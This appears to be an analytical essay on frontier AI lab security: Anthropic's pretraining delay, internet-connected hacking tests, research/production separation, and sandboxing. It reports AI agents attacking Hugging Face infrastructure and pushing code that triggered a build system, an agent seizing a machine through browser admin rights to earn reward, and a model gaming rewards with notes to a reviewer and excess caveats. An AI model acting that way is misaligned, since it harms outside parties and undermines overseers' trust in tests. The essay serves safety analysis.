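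The latest delay is longer, at least six weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

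Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to rule this out.

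A less conspicuous measure might slow the company more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

Separation accounts for only part of this. The November delay is partly for alignment work, and the summer pauses were expensive largely because the labs added protection late and had to stop training and tests already under way while staff rebuilt the underlying systems. A lab that builds its sandboxes and network controls first still pays for extra machines and monitoring, but it can avoid much of the stoppage.

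### Do sealed tests underestimate models?

After the July incidents, some testers proposed connecting hacking tests to the internet on purpose. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) calls this a major shift, because for a generation technology companies have isolated dangerous software when testing it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A criminal's agent can look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. An agent in a sealed test may fail without these, and the lab may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

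Irregular has a stake in this debate because its mistakes put several labs' models online. But the concern is reasonable, and AISI gave a similar reason for leaving internet access open in July.

A sealed test is still enough in many cases, because it gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model reaches the lab's danger threshold without the internet, the lab knows the model needs the strongest safeguards. Only a model that falls a little short needs a more realistic test. Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is, as when Kimi K3 found a benchmark's solutions on GitHub.

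Testers can supply a lot of the missing realism offline, with copies of manuals, attack tools and websites, and with fake passwords for the agent to find. People are harder to copy, so a test of whether an agent can trick a software maintainer needs someone to play the maintainer, and a volunteer is a better choice than a stranger. Lahav himself suggests controlled access for certain models, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how tight the control should be.

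Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". The fact that this already happens is a poor reason to do more of it, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned that there may be victims nobody has discovered yet.

The objection is stronger when a lab wants to know how a model will behave rather than what it can do. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show whether they would have held back on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it there. Running the same test online would give a better answer but would put strangers at risk.

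### Research without production's safeguards

A lab that trusts the separation between research and production may protect its research systems less, assuming that nothing there can reach customers. For example, OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its models' written reasoning focused more on employees' coding agents than on research workloads.

Yet OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggest that its production instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Codex also has an optional second model that reviews commands needing elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. Similarly, the hacking filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the filter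 that checks Claude Code's actions would have blocked two.

These results are a good argument for protecting both sides equally. For a hacking test, a lab can switch off the filters that refuse to help with hacking and keep a reviewer that lets the agent attack the permitted targets and blocks everything else. This answers the usual objection that a test with the filters on would measure only the filters, which is true when the filters refuse to help with hacking at all.

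The boundary would still be necessary with production safeguards in place. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly, about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would still have taken part. Most of the 700 only followed others, so seven might have been enough to break in, though they would probably have done less damage. The reduction is also the best result from preliminary experiments, and a model tested for several days may behave differently.

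### Code that enters production by release

Even a perfect barrier against attacks lets through the code that a lab decides to release. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so an agent's mistake or a deliberately planted flaw could reach customers through the normal release process. A firewall wouldn't block it, because the lab's own staff would be installing it.

OpenAI's agents tried something close to this at Hugging Face. On 13 July, they altered a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. Nobody merged or released the change, but the agents had triggered the repository's automated build and test process, which ran their code and sent a signal out over the network. Human review protects what a company releases, but build and test machines often run a change before anyone has approved it. Like agents, those machines need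 a sandbox without production credentials.

The main defence is still review by a second person, and it weakens as the volume of changes grows. Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes every working day, about 250,000 a year, and one proposed change in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewers then face 25 harmful changes a year. If they catch 99 per cent of them, one gets through about every four years, but if they are rushed and catch only 90 per cent, two or three get through every year.

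Human review has faltered at Anthropic in a similar situation. By spring 2026, its staff were producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks for human review, but reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. Code reviewers under the same pressure are likely to make this mistake too.

A lab should therefore plan for some bad code to reach production. It can install each change on a small share of its servers first, keep the previous version ready to restore, and give each production service access only to the data it needs. These ordinary precautions work whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

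### Other people's systems and the model's behaviour

Separating research from production mainly protects the lab and its customers, while outsiders such as Hugging Face depend on the boundary between research and the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. A lab therefore has to seal its tests off from both its production systems and the internet, and a lack of incidents in production is poor evidence that it has done both.

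Isolation also does little to change what a model tries to do. Anthropic writes that "secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and it wants Claude to behave well even when the other layers fail. This matters in practice because a lab eventually releases most of the models it tests, and customers then connect them to their own email, code and databases, outside the lab's research boundary.

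A badly built sandbox can make a model's behaviour worse, which qualifies this objection. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. If the browser had run with ordinary rights, the agent could not have earned a reward that way.

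Other bad habits don't involve crossing a boundary, so a stronger sandbox can't prevent them. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks.

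Better training cannot yet replace isolation either. Anthropic found that adding alignment tasks to training made its models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, the fault that worried it most in the Mythos 5 incident. But it could not find a single root cause for the fault, and its pre-release tests had not shown that the model would behave so badly. As long as tests can miss behaviour that serious, labs have to build sandboxes assuming that the model inside may try to get out.
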